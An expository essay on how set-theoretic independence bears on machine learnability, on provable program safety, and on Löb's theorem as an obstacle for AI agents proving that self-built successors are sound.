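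In the case that depends on set theory, the points are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the family consists of all finite sets of them. The distribution is spread over at most countably many points, so some finite sets contain nearly all of the probability, and the learner has to name one. It can't return the whole interval, because that is infinite. Returning the sample doesn't work either, because if a million points are equally likely, a sample of 100 contains at most 0.01% of the probability.

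The problem is easy if the points are whole numbers. The learner finds the largest number in the sample and guesses every number up to it, so for a sample of 4, 17 and 9 it guesses all the numbers from 0 to 17. Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, compares this to how the Allies could have estimated German tank production from the highest serial number they had captured. After m draws, the next draw falls outside the guess only if it is larger than all the others. Each of the m + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance is at most 1/(m + 1). After 199 draws, the guess misses at most 0.5% of the probability on average, whatever the distribution. The same method works for any countable set once we list its members.

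A set of size ℵ₁ has no such list. But the axiom of choice lets us order the set so that only countably many points come before any given point. Guessing everything up to the latest point in the sample might still give an infinite set. For example, if we order the whole numbers with the even ones first (0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …), infinitely many numbers come before 3.

The solution is to use a second ordering. For each point x, fix in advance a list of all the points before x, which is possible because there are only countably many. The learner then does three things:

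1. It keeps the latest point in the sample, x.
2. It looks up the list for x and keeps the sample point that is furthest along it, y.
3. It guesses x, y and everything before y in that list.

Suppose the learner uses the even-first ordering, the sample is 4, 10 and 3, and the list for 3 begins 1, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. The learner keeps 3 and then 10, and guesses the finite set {3, 1, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10}. The next draw can fall outside the guess only if the learner would have kept it as one of the two points had it been in the sample. After m draws, the chance of that is at most 2/(m + 1), so after 199 draws the guess misses at most 1% of the probability on average.

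A set of size ℵ₂ needs three steps, and in general a set of size ℵₖ needs k + 1 steps. If the continuum hypothesis is true, the interval from 0 to 1 has size ℵ₁, so the two-step learner works on it.

### Alice, Bob and the size of the continuum

Ben-David and colleagues turn the problem into a game to show that no better method exists. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends Bob a few of them. Bob must name a finite set that contains all of Alice's points. Alice and Bob agree on a strategy beforehand, and the question is how many points Alice needs to send.

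One point is enough if the whole set is countable, but not if it is uncountable. Suppose one point were enough for an uncountable set, and choose an infinite list of distinct points y₁, y₂, y₃, … from it. Bob's answer to each of these points is finite, so together his answers contain only countably many points, and some point x is in none of them. If Alice is given x and y₁, she can't send y₁, because Bob's answer to y₁ doesn't contain x, so she has to send x. The same is true for every other point in the list, so Bob's answer to x must contain the whole list, which is impossible because his answers are finite.

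Repeating this kind of argument shows that a set of size ℵₖ needs exactly k + 1 points. For sets of size ℵω or larger, no fixed number is enough.

Any successful learner would also give Alice and Bob a strategy. Suppose a learner needs d examples to capture two-thirds of the probability with reasonable confidence, and Alice has more than 3d/2 points. If all her points are equally likely, some sample of d of them leads the learner to a guess that contains at least two-thirds of her points. That is more than d points, so the guess includes one that wasn't in the sample. Alice can drop this point, because Bob can recover it by running the learner. She repeats this until at most 3d/2 points are left.

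A learner for the interval therefore exists exactly when the continuum is smaller than ℵω, which ZFC neither proves nor refutes.

Ben-David and colleagues also conclude that nothing like the VC dimension can characterise learnability for this problem. Three points and eight classifiers are enough to confirm that a VC dimension is at least 3. Such finite evidence is the same in any two models of ZFC (structures in which all its axioms hold) that contain the same points and classifiers, but learnability can differ between them. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners*, replies that this conclusion depends on a controversial philosophical position. Someone who believes that the continuum has one true size could say that only one of the two models describes it correctly.

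### Learning from positive examples only

Researchers later found the same independence in estimating how common a class is in unlabelled data, in learning by trial and error from rewards, and in classification with many categories, each time by relating the problem to estimating the maximum. A preprint by Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, uses a different method to prove independence for a problem closer to ordinary classification.

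The learner sees only positive examples, but its mistakes on negative cases count too. Medical records are like this, since they list confirmed cases of a disease but rarely show that someone doesn't have it. The learner must be "proper", meaning it returns a classifier from the given class. It must also be deterministic, and its answer can't depend on the order of the examples.

The class that causes the trouble is simple to describe. Take an infinite set A and a list of extra points b₁, b₂, b₃, …, the markers. The class contains every set with a single member, and also the sets

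hⱼ = A ∪ {bⱼ}

for j = 1, 2, 3, and so on. Its VC dimension is two. Suppose the learner sees many different points, all from A. The right answer must be one of the hⱼ, but nothing in the sample indicates which. The set A would be a safe answer, but it isn't in the class, and a set with a single member would miss nearly all the positive cases. So the learner has to choose some hⱼ, and bⱼ might be a very common negative case.

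A randomised learner can choose j at random from 1 to 100. Each wrong marker then gets into the answer with probability at most 1%, so the expected error from wrong markers is at most 1%. ZFC proves that a learner of this kind succeeds, whatever the size of A. A deterministic learner has to get a substitute for the random choice from the sample itself.

It can do so if A is no larger than the continuum, because every point of A can then have its own real number as a label. The learner goes through a fixed list of the rational numbers until it finds one that splits the sample into two reasonably large parts. It counts the examples below the split, and a fixed code turns the split and the count into j. The exact count is hard to predict, just as 1,000 tosses of a fair coin give exactly 500 heads only about 2.5% of the time. With n examples, the chance of including any particular wrong marker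 is at most 2/n^(1/3), or 2% for a million examples. (If one point makes up nearly the whole sample, the learner returns just that point, and if a marker appears in the sample, it gives away the answer.)

If A is much larger, every deterministic learner fails. "Much larger" here means at least ℶω (beth-omega), the smallest size above the whole numbers, the set of all their subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. Fix the number of examples n, and colour each set of n points from A according to the learner's answer: colour 0 for a single point and colour j for hⱼ. There are only countably many colours. A theorem by Paul Erdős and Richard Rado then provides an infinite part of A in which all sets of n points have the same colour. (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra credit the AI model GPT-6-Pro with the suggestion to use this theorem.)

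An adversary draws the examples from a large finite set of these points, so that repeats are unlikely. If the colour is 0, the learner keeps returning single points and misses almost everything. If the colour is j, it always returns hⱼ, so the adversary makes hⱼ₊₁ the right answer and gives bⱼ half the probability. In both cases, the error is at least ½ with probability at least ¾.

When A has size exactly ℵω, ZFC cannot decide whether a deterministic learner exists. In some models of ZFC, the set of all subsets of an infinite set is always just one size larger than the set itself. In these models ℵω equals ℶω, so no deterministic learner exists. Cohen's method of forcing can add new real numbers to such a model until the continuum is larger than ℵω. The set A and all the classifiers stay the same, but the points of A can now have real numbers as labels, so a learner exists. Estimating the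 maximum, by contrast, is impossible when the continuum is large.

### Smaller domains

On any domain smaller than ℵω, ZFC does prove a test for deterministic learnability. A class is learnable exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Its VC dimension is finite.
- For any sample, there is a short list of classifiers that fit it, in which each point that the sample doesn't force to be positive appears only rarely. How long the list has to be depends only on how rare "rarely" is.
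- If we see a single positive point x, the set of all points that x forces to be positive is itself in the class.

The first two conditions are enough for a randomised learner. A deterministic learner also needs the third, because a sample in which every example is the same point has no variation to use in place of coin tosses. The marker class meets all three conditions but can't be learned on very large domains, so the conditions aren't sufficient there.

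Alice and Bob's game shows why they are sufficient below ℵω. Alice can reduce every sample to at most k points, for some fixed k. All the samples for which she sends the same message lie inside Bob's finite answer, so only finitely many of them have a given size. For a finite group of samples, we can choose the learner's answers in advance so that any particular wrong point appears in only a few of those answers.

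Every countable domain has fewer than ℵω elements. The set of all texts, images and files a computer can store is countable, since each is a finite string of bits.

### Learners that no computer could run

All these theorems count any function as a learner, even one that no program could compute. The two-step learner for the interval depends on an ordering of the real numbers that the axiom of choice provides, and nobody has described such an ordering explicitly.

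Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, proves that no Borel measurable learner can estimate the maximum on the interval, whatever the size of the continuum. Borel measurable functions are, roughly, those one can build from continuous functions by repeatedly taking limits. Requiring the learner to be Borel measurable is a weak restriction, since it still allows many functions that no computer could evaluate.

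Hart's argument is easiest to follow for continuous functions. Suppose Alice reduces m + 1 points to m by dropping one, and her rule is continuous. If the points move slightly, she still drops the one in the same position, say the last. So if we hold the first m points still and slide the last one along a short stretch, Alice sends the same message for infinitely many different sets. Bob's finite answer can't contain all the points she dropped. A Borel measurable rule is continuous on a large part of the space, which is enough for a similar argument. Hart suggests changing the paper's title to "EMX-learning is impossible", where EMX stands for estimating the maximum.

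This conclusion seems right for anything we would want to call learning on the interval. Taylor adds that the original proof uses only the number of points in the interval. He suggests keeping only the numbers whose digits a program can print. There are countably many of these, so the method for whole numbers works, although no program can produce the list that the method needs.

Hart's theorem doesn't apply directly to the marker class, because the A in the independent case isn't a set of real numbers. But if A is the interval, ZFC proves that a deterministic learner exists, and this learner only compares numbers and counts. The independence appears only when ZFC can't determine whether the points of A could be labeled with real numbers, and no camera or database produces such points.

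### Learnability that no program can decide

Some questions about learnability remain unanswerable even when learners must be programs or domains must be countable. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) uses only whole numbers and classes that a program can list. For every program M, Caro constructs a class that is PAC learnable exactly when M halts. An algorithm that could decide which classes are learnable would therefore solve the halting problem.

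Caro also constructs a class that is learnable exactly when a given theory, such as ZFC, is consistent. Each whole number stands for a pair of theorems of ZFC, and a classifier in the class may label a number positive only if one theorem in the pair is the negation of the other. If ZFC is consistent, there are no such pairs, so the class contains only the classifier that always answers "no", and there is nothing to learn. If ZFC is inconsistent, there are infinitely many such pairs, the class's classifiers can label them in any way, and its VC dimension is infinite. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that the class is learnable.

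Sterkenburg shows how general this is. If only some of the classes that programs can list from a fixed stock of classifiers are learnable, Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide which ones are. Learnability is then independent of ZFC for infinitely many of these classes, provided that ZFC proves only true statements about whole numbers.

These cases differ from estimating the maximum because they are statements of arithmetic, and adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC doesn't make any new statements of arithmetic provable. As Sterkenburg notes, most experts on the foundations of mathematics think that such statements are true or false even if the axioms don't settle them. There is much less agreement that this holds for statements about the continuum.

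Sterkenburg also proves that a class can be PAC learnable even though no program can learn it. In his example, the classifier hₛ labels a program positive if it halts within s steps when run on its own code. The class of all these classifiers has VC dimension 1, so it is PAC learnable in the usual sense. If a program could learn this class, we could use it to compute, for any long enough list of programs, a pattern of halting and not halting that no hₛ matches. But Sterkenburg constructs a list of programs that compute the pattern for their own list and then halt or run forever according to it. Some hₛ therefore matches the pattern, which is a contradiction. This result is more relevant to engineers than the continuum hypothesis, because it concerns learners that have to run on a computer.

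### Which guarantees are exposed

The two results that depend on the size of the continuum both concern whether some function exists, without requiring a way to construct it. They allow functions of any complexity, and they apply to uncountable domains where only the number of points matters. For the interval, ZFC settles the question if the learner must be Borel measurable or if the domain is restricted to a countable set.

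None of the safety guarantees proposed for real systems seems to have this combination. The seL4 theorem is about one program. Proofs about ReLU networks often cover uncountably many inputs, but each concerns a fixed network with finitely many weights. If those weights are rational, Tarski's procedure for the real numbers can decide whether the property holds. Dalrymple and colleagues want evidence that a given AI system meets its specification, rather than a proof that some safe system exists.

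PAC guarantees also assume that future cases will come from the same distribution as the examples, which is a more practical weakness. An attacker who chooses unusual inputs breaks that assumption, whatever the size of the continuum.

A safety theorem could depend on which axioms of set theory are assumed if it claimed that a safe controller exists for something like a robot arm with continuously varying positions, and if it counted every mathematical function as a controller. Such a theorem would be of little use to engineers until someone found a controller that a computer could run, and they would then need a proof that this controller is safe.

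## Can a dispute about axioms change whether a program is provably safe?

The learning problems that depend on the size of the continuum involve infinite sets too large for any computer to store. A claim that a program never does something forbidden is simpler, because it concerns only whole numbers: inputs, step counts and the contents of memory. Disputes about the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis do not affect which of these claims people can prove. Disputes about stronger axioms can, as a very short program shows.

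### A program that looks for a contradiction

Consider a program that goes through every possible text in order of length and does two things with each:

1. It checks whether the text is a valid ZFC proof of 0 = 1.
2. If it is, the program opens a network connection, which its specification forbids. Otherwise it moves on to the next text.

ZFC proves 0 = 1 exactly when it is inconsistent, so

the program never opens a connection ⇔ ZFC is consistent.

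ZFC proves this equivalence, so a ZFC proof that the program is safe would also prove ZFC's consistency. If ZFC is consistent, the program is safe, but the second incompleteness theorem implies that ZFC can't prove it. This reasoning also applies to Shiraishi's quantum system and one of Caro's learning problems, which encode the same kind of search.

Anyone could still run this program in a sandbox that blocks all connections, and ZFC can prove that the sandbox blocks them whatever the search finds.

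### How small such a program can be

Researchers measure the size of these programs with Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The forbidden event is usually halting.

*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a machine with 7,910 states that ZFC can't prove runs forever, if ZFC is consistent. The machine searches for a counterexample to a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman about graphs whose nodes are finite sets of fractions. Yedidia and Aaronson expected that a machine that searched through ZFC proofs instead would need far more states. They also saved states by having the machine write a compact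 program on its tape and then interpret it. Without this, the machine would have needed 340,943 states.

Friedman's statement is equivalent to the consistency of SRP, a theory that adds axioms about very large infinite sets to ZFC. The result therefore involves two assumptions, which Aaronson states separately in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that the machine runs forever, because such a proof would establish the consistency of SRP and therefore of ZFC. Concluding that the machine does run forever requires the stronger assumption that SRP is consistent. If the machine halted, SRP would be inconsistent, but ZFC might still be consistent. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Friedman has never published a proof of the result about SRP.

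Later machines avoid both problems by searching directly for a contradiction in set theory. Stefan O'Rear built one with 748 states in the same month, and *The Undecidability of BB(748)* (Riebel, 2023) explained it in detail and removed three states. By early November 2026 the record was 215 states, which gives a table of only 430 entries. Vladimir Reshetnikov set it on 21 October, and it was the fourth record that month. BusyBeaverWiki, which volunteers maintain without peer review, links the last three records to formal proofs in the proof checker Rocq, written with the help of AI models.

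The smallest machine for which ZFC can't settle whether it halts has between 6 and 215 states. The lower limit comes from *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), which proves that a five-state machine started on a blank tape halts within 47,176,870 steps or not at all. We can therefore settle any such machine by running it for that long, and the proof uses only ordinary set theory.

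Aaronson once conjectured that 20 states are enough for a machine that ZFC can't settle, and suggested in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that the true number might be 7, 8 or 9. This is only a guess, based partly on how complicated the behaviour of very small machines has turned out to be. If it is right, a programmer might accidentally write code that ZFC can't settle. So far, people have built every known example on purpose.

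### Why consistency is enough

A consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic can't prove that an unsafe program is safe. To see why, suppose such a theory T proves that a program P never does the forbidden thing, but P is unsafe.

1. Since P is unsafe, there is an input x on which it does the forbidden thing after some number of steps s.
2. Running P on x for s steps is a finite calculation, and basic arithmetic is enough to prove the result of any finite calculation. So T proves that P does the forbidden thing on x after s steps.
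3. T therefore proves that P is unsafe.
4. T also proves that P is safe, so T is inconsistent, which contradicts our assumption.

The axioms of T don't need to be true in any deeper sense. A person who thinks infinite sets are a fiction can still rely on a safety proof that uses them, as long as they believe the fiction never leads to a contradiction. David Hilbert hoped to justify all of infinite mathematics in this way.

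Proofs that a program is unsafe are less reliable. Let T′ be ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, then so is T′, since a contradiction in T′ would give a ZFC proof that ZFC is consistent. Yet T′ proves that the contradiction-searching program will eventually open a connection, which is false. It proves that some text is a proof of 0 = 1, while also proving, for each particular text, that it is not one. A developer should therefore ask for an actual exploit, not just a proof that one exists.

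A reader of Aaronson's blog made a related point about the 7,910-state machine. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that the machine runs forever. But ZFC might still "prove" that the machine halts, even if the machine never does, unless we also assume that ZFC proves no false Σ1 statements.

If two consistent theories disagree about whether a program is safe, the one that proves it safe must be right. This helps with "never fails" claims, but not with "always answers" claims, which have the form

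∀x ∃s (the program answers request x within s steps).

The claim that a program answers every request is a Π2 statement. It is false if the program runs forever on some request, and in general no finite calculation can confirm that it does. To trust a proof of such a claim, we have to believe that the theory proves no false Σ1 statements, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. T′, for example, proves the false Σ1 statement that the contradiction-searching program eventually finishes its search.

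### Choice and the continuum hypothesis

The axiom of choice states that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can describe how it picks. Some mathematicians distrust the axiom because it proves that certain objects exist without giving an example, such as the ordering of the real numbers that one of the learners for the interval relied on. But Yedidia and Aaronson note that ZF, which is ZFC without this axiom, proves exactly the same statements of arithmetic as ZFC. Statements about whether a program halts are statements of arithmetic, so dropping the axiom doesn't change which of them can be proved.

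The reason is a construction that Gödel published in 1938. It builds sets in stages, starting from nothing. Each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from the sets already present, and the stages continue past every infinite number. The resulting collection is called L, the constructible universe. Gödel proved in ZF that the axioms of ZF, the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis all hold in L. Choice holds because we can order the sets in L by the stage at which they appear and the formula that defines them, then choose the first member of each nonempty set.

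Now suppose someone has used choice and the continuum hypothesis to prove that a program never escapes its sandbox.

1. All the axioms in the proof hold in L, so its conclusion holds in L as well.
2. L has the same whole numbers as the full universe of sets, with the same addition and multiplication. The conclusion concerns only whole numbers, so it means the same thing inside L and outside it.
3. The program therefore never escapes, and this argument uses only the axioms of ZF.

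A program could make the conversion by replacing "set" with "set in L" throughout the proof and adding Gödel's proofs that the axioms hold there. The same argument applies to "always answers" claims and every other statement of arithmetic. Rejecting the continuum hypothesis doesn't make any new statements of arithmetic provable either, because Cohen's method of forcing adds real numbers but no whole numbers.

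Some claims about control systems go beyond arithmetic because they involve infinite sequences, of which there are uncountably many. An example is "for every endless sequence of gusts, there is a sequence of corrections that keeps the drone in its airspace forever". Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1961 that L and the full universe also agree about statements of this form, in which "for every infinite sequence of whole numbers, there is another such that" comes before a statement of arithmetic. The same is true when the statement begins "there is a sequence such that for every other sequence".

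Shoenfield's proof reduces the statement to whether a certain tree in L has an infinite branch. If L contains no such branch, it contains a way to label the tree with ordinals (numbers that continue counting past the whole numbers) so that the labels get smaller at every step along a branch. Ordinals can't keep getting smaller forever, so the same labelling rules out an infinite branch outside L too.

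BusyBeaverWiki cites Shoenfield's theorem to explain why the axiom of choice doesn't affect which machines people can prove to run forever, although Gödel's construction is enough to show this. Neither result covers the claim that a learner exists for the interval from 0 to 1. Such a learner is an arbitrary function on uncountably many samples, so no single sequence of whole numbers can describe it.

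### Classical and constructive logic

Constructive mathematicians don't accept "A or not A" as a general law of logic. They accept a proof that a number with some property exists only if it gives a method for finding one. Removing "A or not A" from Peano arithmetic gives a constructive theory called Heyting arithmetic, which proves fewer theorems but exactly the same Π1 and Π2 statements.

If Peano arithmetic proves that a program never fails, Heyting arithmetic proves it too. This follows from a translation that Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen found independently in 1933. It replaces "A or B" with "A and B are not both false", and "some n has the property" with "it is not true that every n lacks the property". Gödel and Gentzen showed that each theorem of Peano arithmetic becomes a theorem of Heyting arithmetic after translation. A "never fails" claim is a Π1 claim, which states only that every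 case passes a finite check. Constructive mathematicians accept that each finite check either succeeds or fails, so the translated claim is equivalent to the original.

An "always answers" claim becomes weaker under the translation. Let A be the statement that the program answers request x at some step, and let ⊥ stand for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The translation gives a constructive proof only that it is impossible for the program never to answer x:

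(∀s (the program answers x at step s → ⊥)) → ⊥

In 1978 Friedman found a simple way to recover the original claim. The only special fact about ⊥ that constructive logic uses is that everything follows from it. With a few adjustments to the other formulas, we can therefore replace ⊥ with A throughout the proof, and every step remains valid. The conclusion becomes

(∀s (the program answers x at step s → A)) → A

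The condition before the last arrow is now true, because if the program answers at step s, then it answers at some step. So A follows, which means the program answers x. Friedman also proved a version of this result for ZF and a constructive set theory with corresponding axioms.

Classical arithmetic does prove some more complicated statements that constructive arithmetic can't. For example, it proves in one line that every program is either safe or unsafe. A constructive proof would give a method for telling which, and Turing's theorem rules out such a method. But a developer who wants a proof about one program doesn't need this general statement.

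### Axioms that add strength

An axiom can make new safety claims provable if it increases the theory's consistency strength, which roughly means that the new theory can prove the old one consistent. The simplest way to strengthen ZFC is to add the axiom "ZFC is consistent". The new theory immediately proves that the contradiction-searching program is safe.

Large cardinal axioms do this less directly. They state that there are infinite sets of sizes that ZFC can't prove to exist. One such size is an inaccessible cardinal κ. It is larger than ℵ₀, and we can't reach it from smaller sizes by taking all the subsets of a set or by combining fewer than κ smaller sets. If we build sets in stages, taking all subsets each time, the sets we have after κ stages satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. A theory whose axioms all hold in some structure can't prove a contradiction. So ZFC with the axiom "there is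 an inaccessible cardinal" proves that ZFC is consistent and that our program never opens a connection.

In this case, people who accept different axioms can prove different programs safe. But trust in the proof depends on whether the new axiom leads to a contradiction, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about whether inaccessible cardinals exist. The argument about consistency gives someone who regards these cardinals as a consistent fiction good reason to believe the program is safe, while someone who suspects a hidden contradiction has good reason to reject the proof.

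A stronger theory has the same problem with its own consistency. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine whose safety is unprovable even assuming that arbitrarily large "subtle" cardinals exist, which are much larger than the smallest inaccessible ones. Peano arithmetic can't prove the safety of a particular 372-state machine, but ZFC can prove that this machine never halts.

A theory can gain strength without assuming infinite sets. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic a single true fact, the largest number of steps that any 215-state machine takes before it halts. The new theory can prove that the 215-state machine searching for a contradiction in ZF is still running after that many steps, and therefore that it never halts and ZF is consistent. But we have no way of finding out what the number is.

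Some people who use proof checkers already rely on a theory stronger than ZF. Rocq's theory, for example, has greater consistency strength, although the proof about five-state machines doesn't use the extra strength.

Stronger axioms can also shorten the safety proof for a program on a real computer, where the search ends when the memory is full. If the memory has room only for texts of up to n symbols, ZFC can prove the program safe by checking all of those texts. Pavel Pudlák published a proof in 1986 that, if ZFC is consistent, the length of the shortest ZFC proof that the program is safe grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. With the extra axiom that ZFC is consistent, a few lines are enough, even when n is in the billions.

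### Looking for a natural example

No natural safety claim about an ordinary program is known to need axioms beyond ZFC. The small machines search for a contradiction, or for a counterexample to a statement chosen because it implies consistency. Friedman has been looking since the 1960s for natural statements of arithmetic that ZFC can't settle, but Aaronson called the results "alien" and far from anything he would otherwise have had reason to study.

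Peano arithmetic can't prove some natural statements, but Aaronson pointed out that the ones he knew were Π2. One is Goodstein's theorem, which is about a procedure that starts with any whole number. We write the number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, then replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Next we write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, we then get 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², we get 3³ − 1 = 26, then 41, then 60, and the numbers keep growing for an extremely long time.

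Goodstein's theorem states that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, so a program that computes one always stops. This is easy to prove in ZFC but impossible to prove in Peano arithmetic, so the choice of theory matters for a natural claim that a program always answers. The difference has little practical importance, because starting from 4 the program needs more than 10^100,000,000 steps. A user would set a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property.

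A claim can also be hard to prove without being independent of ZFC. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* describes a 25-state machine that halts exactly when some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture. Nobody has proved that this machine runs forever or shown that ZFC can't prove it. A 744-state machine halts exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is false. That hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof of it, produced with the AI model Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent software checks found no errors, although mathematicians have not yet formally recognised the proof.

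The seL4 proof, one of the largest about real software, uses higher-order logic. ZFC can prove this logic consistent, so the proof didn't need ZFC's full strength.

Proof checkers are the most important exception. A natural safety claim about a checker for ZFC is that it never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. If the checker has no bugs, this claim is equivalent to the consistency of ZFC, so proving it requires a stronger theory. A weaker specification is that the checker accepts only texts that follow the rules of ZFC. The axioms of ZFC are enough to prove this, but the proof leaves open whether the rules themselves can lead to a contradiction.

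## Can a system prove that its own reasoning, or its successor's, is sound?

People can prove that a ZFC checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1 by working in a stronger theory. But an AI system that acts only on proofs, and may build its own replacement, has to justify the replacement in the theory it already uses. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem limits what the system can prove in that theory.

### Löb's theorem

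Let T be a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let Prov(A) be the arithmetical statement that T proves A. The claim that T is sound amounts to

Prov(A) → A

for every statement A. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only for statements A that it proves anyway. Suppose, for example, that Peano arithmetic can't prove Goldbach's conjecture. Then it also can't prove the much more modest claim that if it proved the conjecture, the conjecture would be true.

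The theorem follows quickly from the second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves Prov(A) → A but does not prove A.

1. Because T does not prove A, adding "A is false" to T causes no contradiction. Call the resulting theory T*.
2. T* proves that A is false, and it also proves Prov(A) → A. So it proves that T does not prove A.
3. T* can repeat the reasoning in step 1, so it proves that T* is consistent.
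4. This contradicts the second incompleteness theorem, so the supposition was wrong.

### An agent that builds its successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked out what this means for an AI system that may replace itself. They wanted agents that "tile", meaning that each agent can approve a successor of the same design.

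Suppose agent A₁ has a goal G, such as "no program ever leaves the sandbox". It takes an action only if it finds a proof in the theory T that the action achieves G. A₁ aims to hand over to A₂, which follows the same rule with the same theory but finds proofs faster.

1. A₁ may build A₂ only if it can prove in T that G will hold whatever action b A₂ takes.
2. A₁ has read A₂'s code, so it can prove that A₂ does b only if T proves "if A₂ does b, then G".
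3. Suppose A₂ does b. Then step 2 gives Prov(if A₂ does b, then G).
4. To conclude that G holds, A₁ needs the implication Prov(if A₂ does b, then G) → (if A₂ does b, then G).
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if T already proves "if A₂ does b, then G".

So A₁ can't rely on A₂'s rule. It would have to find a proof for every action A₂ might take, and if it could do that, it would hardly need A₂. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. It prevents A₁ from satisfying what *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes as the Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting what it will do. People often do this, as when someone is sure that a chess program will beat them without knowing any of its moves.

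*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) explains that the same problem arises even if the second machine only proves theorems. Suppose machine M may take an action once it has established a statement A₀. Its assistant, which works in the same theory, reports that it has proved A₀. M can conclude Prov(A₀) but not A₀, so it has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already predict the result. If the proof is too long to check, M can never act.

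Weaver shows that letting M act on Prov(A₀) as well as on A₀ does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the action requires "for every n, A(n)", and M has proved that, for every n, T proves A(n). M still can't always conclude that A(n) holds for every n. For example, let A(n) be "text number n is not a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that every A(n) is provable in T, because if text n is not such a proof, a finite check confirms this, and if it is one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If M could then conclude that every A(n) holds, it would have proved T's consistency in T.

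Telling M to ignore the word "provable" wherever it occurs doesn't work either. Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1". Without the references to provability, this becomes "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is for each successor to use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₖ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, and so on down to T₀. An agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor that acts on proofs in T₀. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) equates this forced loss of strength with the Löbian obstacle.

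Even with this decline, a system that replaces itself once a day for a century only needs to start at T₃₆₅₂₅, and anyone who believes that Peano arithmetic is sound should accept that theory too. But the designers have to limit the number of replacements in advance, and the guarantee ends when the system reaches that limit. Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied how to continue such sequences of theories past every finite stage, using ordinals to index the later stages. Starting from one of these stages lets the system choose the limit itself, but the sequence of successors still ends because ordinals cannot decrease forever.

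### Sequences that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which no agent's theory falls below a chosen strength. Weaver calls the constructions clever but "nonstandard", and suspects that this quality is unavoidable.

For "never" goals, such as keeping programs in a sandbox, a sequence can even use only true axioms. A consistent theory can't prove that an unsafe program is safe, so each agent has to prove only that the next agent's theory is consistent. Let C₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let Cₖ₊₁ be Cₖ plus the axiom "Cₖ is consistent". Number all the texts that could be ZFC proofs. The theory Tₙ of the nth agent is then Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

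if text number m is the first ZFC proof of 0 = 1, then Cₘ₋ₙ is consistent.

Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases:

- If ZFC is consistent, then so is Tₙ₊₁, because ZFC proves all its axioms.
- If ZFC is inconsistent, let m be the number of its first proof of 0 = 1. (A finite check shows that m is larger than n.) The extra axiom of Tₙ₊₁ then says only that Cₘ₋ₙ₋₁ is consistent, which is an axiom of Cₘ₋ₙ. By the extra axiom of Tₙ, the theory Cₘ₋ₙ is consistent, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent too.

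If ZFC is consistent, the extra axioms are all true, because the situation they describe never arises. But these agents can trust their successors only if none of them assumes that ZFC is consistent. That assumption would make the extra axioms redundant, so all the agents would have the same theory and the obstacle would return.

### The procrastination paradox

Goals that require something to happen eventually are harder. Yudkowsky described the problem in 2013, and one version involves a button that someone has to press sooner or later. Each day a new agent takes over. It presses the button unless it can prove in its own theory that a later agent will. Suppose each agent's theory proves that the next agent's theory is sound. Today's agent can then reason as follows:

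1. Tomorrow's agent will press the button unless it proves that a later agent will.
2. If it presses the button, a later agent than today's has pressed it.
3. If it proves that a later agent will press the button, that is true, because its theory is sound.
4. Either way, someone will press the button after today.

So today's agent doesn't press the button. Every other agent does the same, so nobody ever presses it, and each theory in the sequence has proved a false statement. Therefore, if each theory in an endless sequence proves the next one sound, the theories can't all be sound.

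The earlier sequence escapes the paradox because its agents vouch only for consistency, and a consistent theory can still prove a false Σ1 statement such as "some later agent presses the button". A finite sequence of weaker theories also escapes it, because the last agent has no one to defer to and must press the button. A deadline helps for the same reason.

### Weaver's assertible statements

Weaver's solution is to give the machine a weaker notion than truth. He adds to T a predicate Assert(A), meaning that there is a perfect justification for asserting A. Its main rule works in one direction only:

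A → Assert(A)

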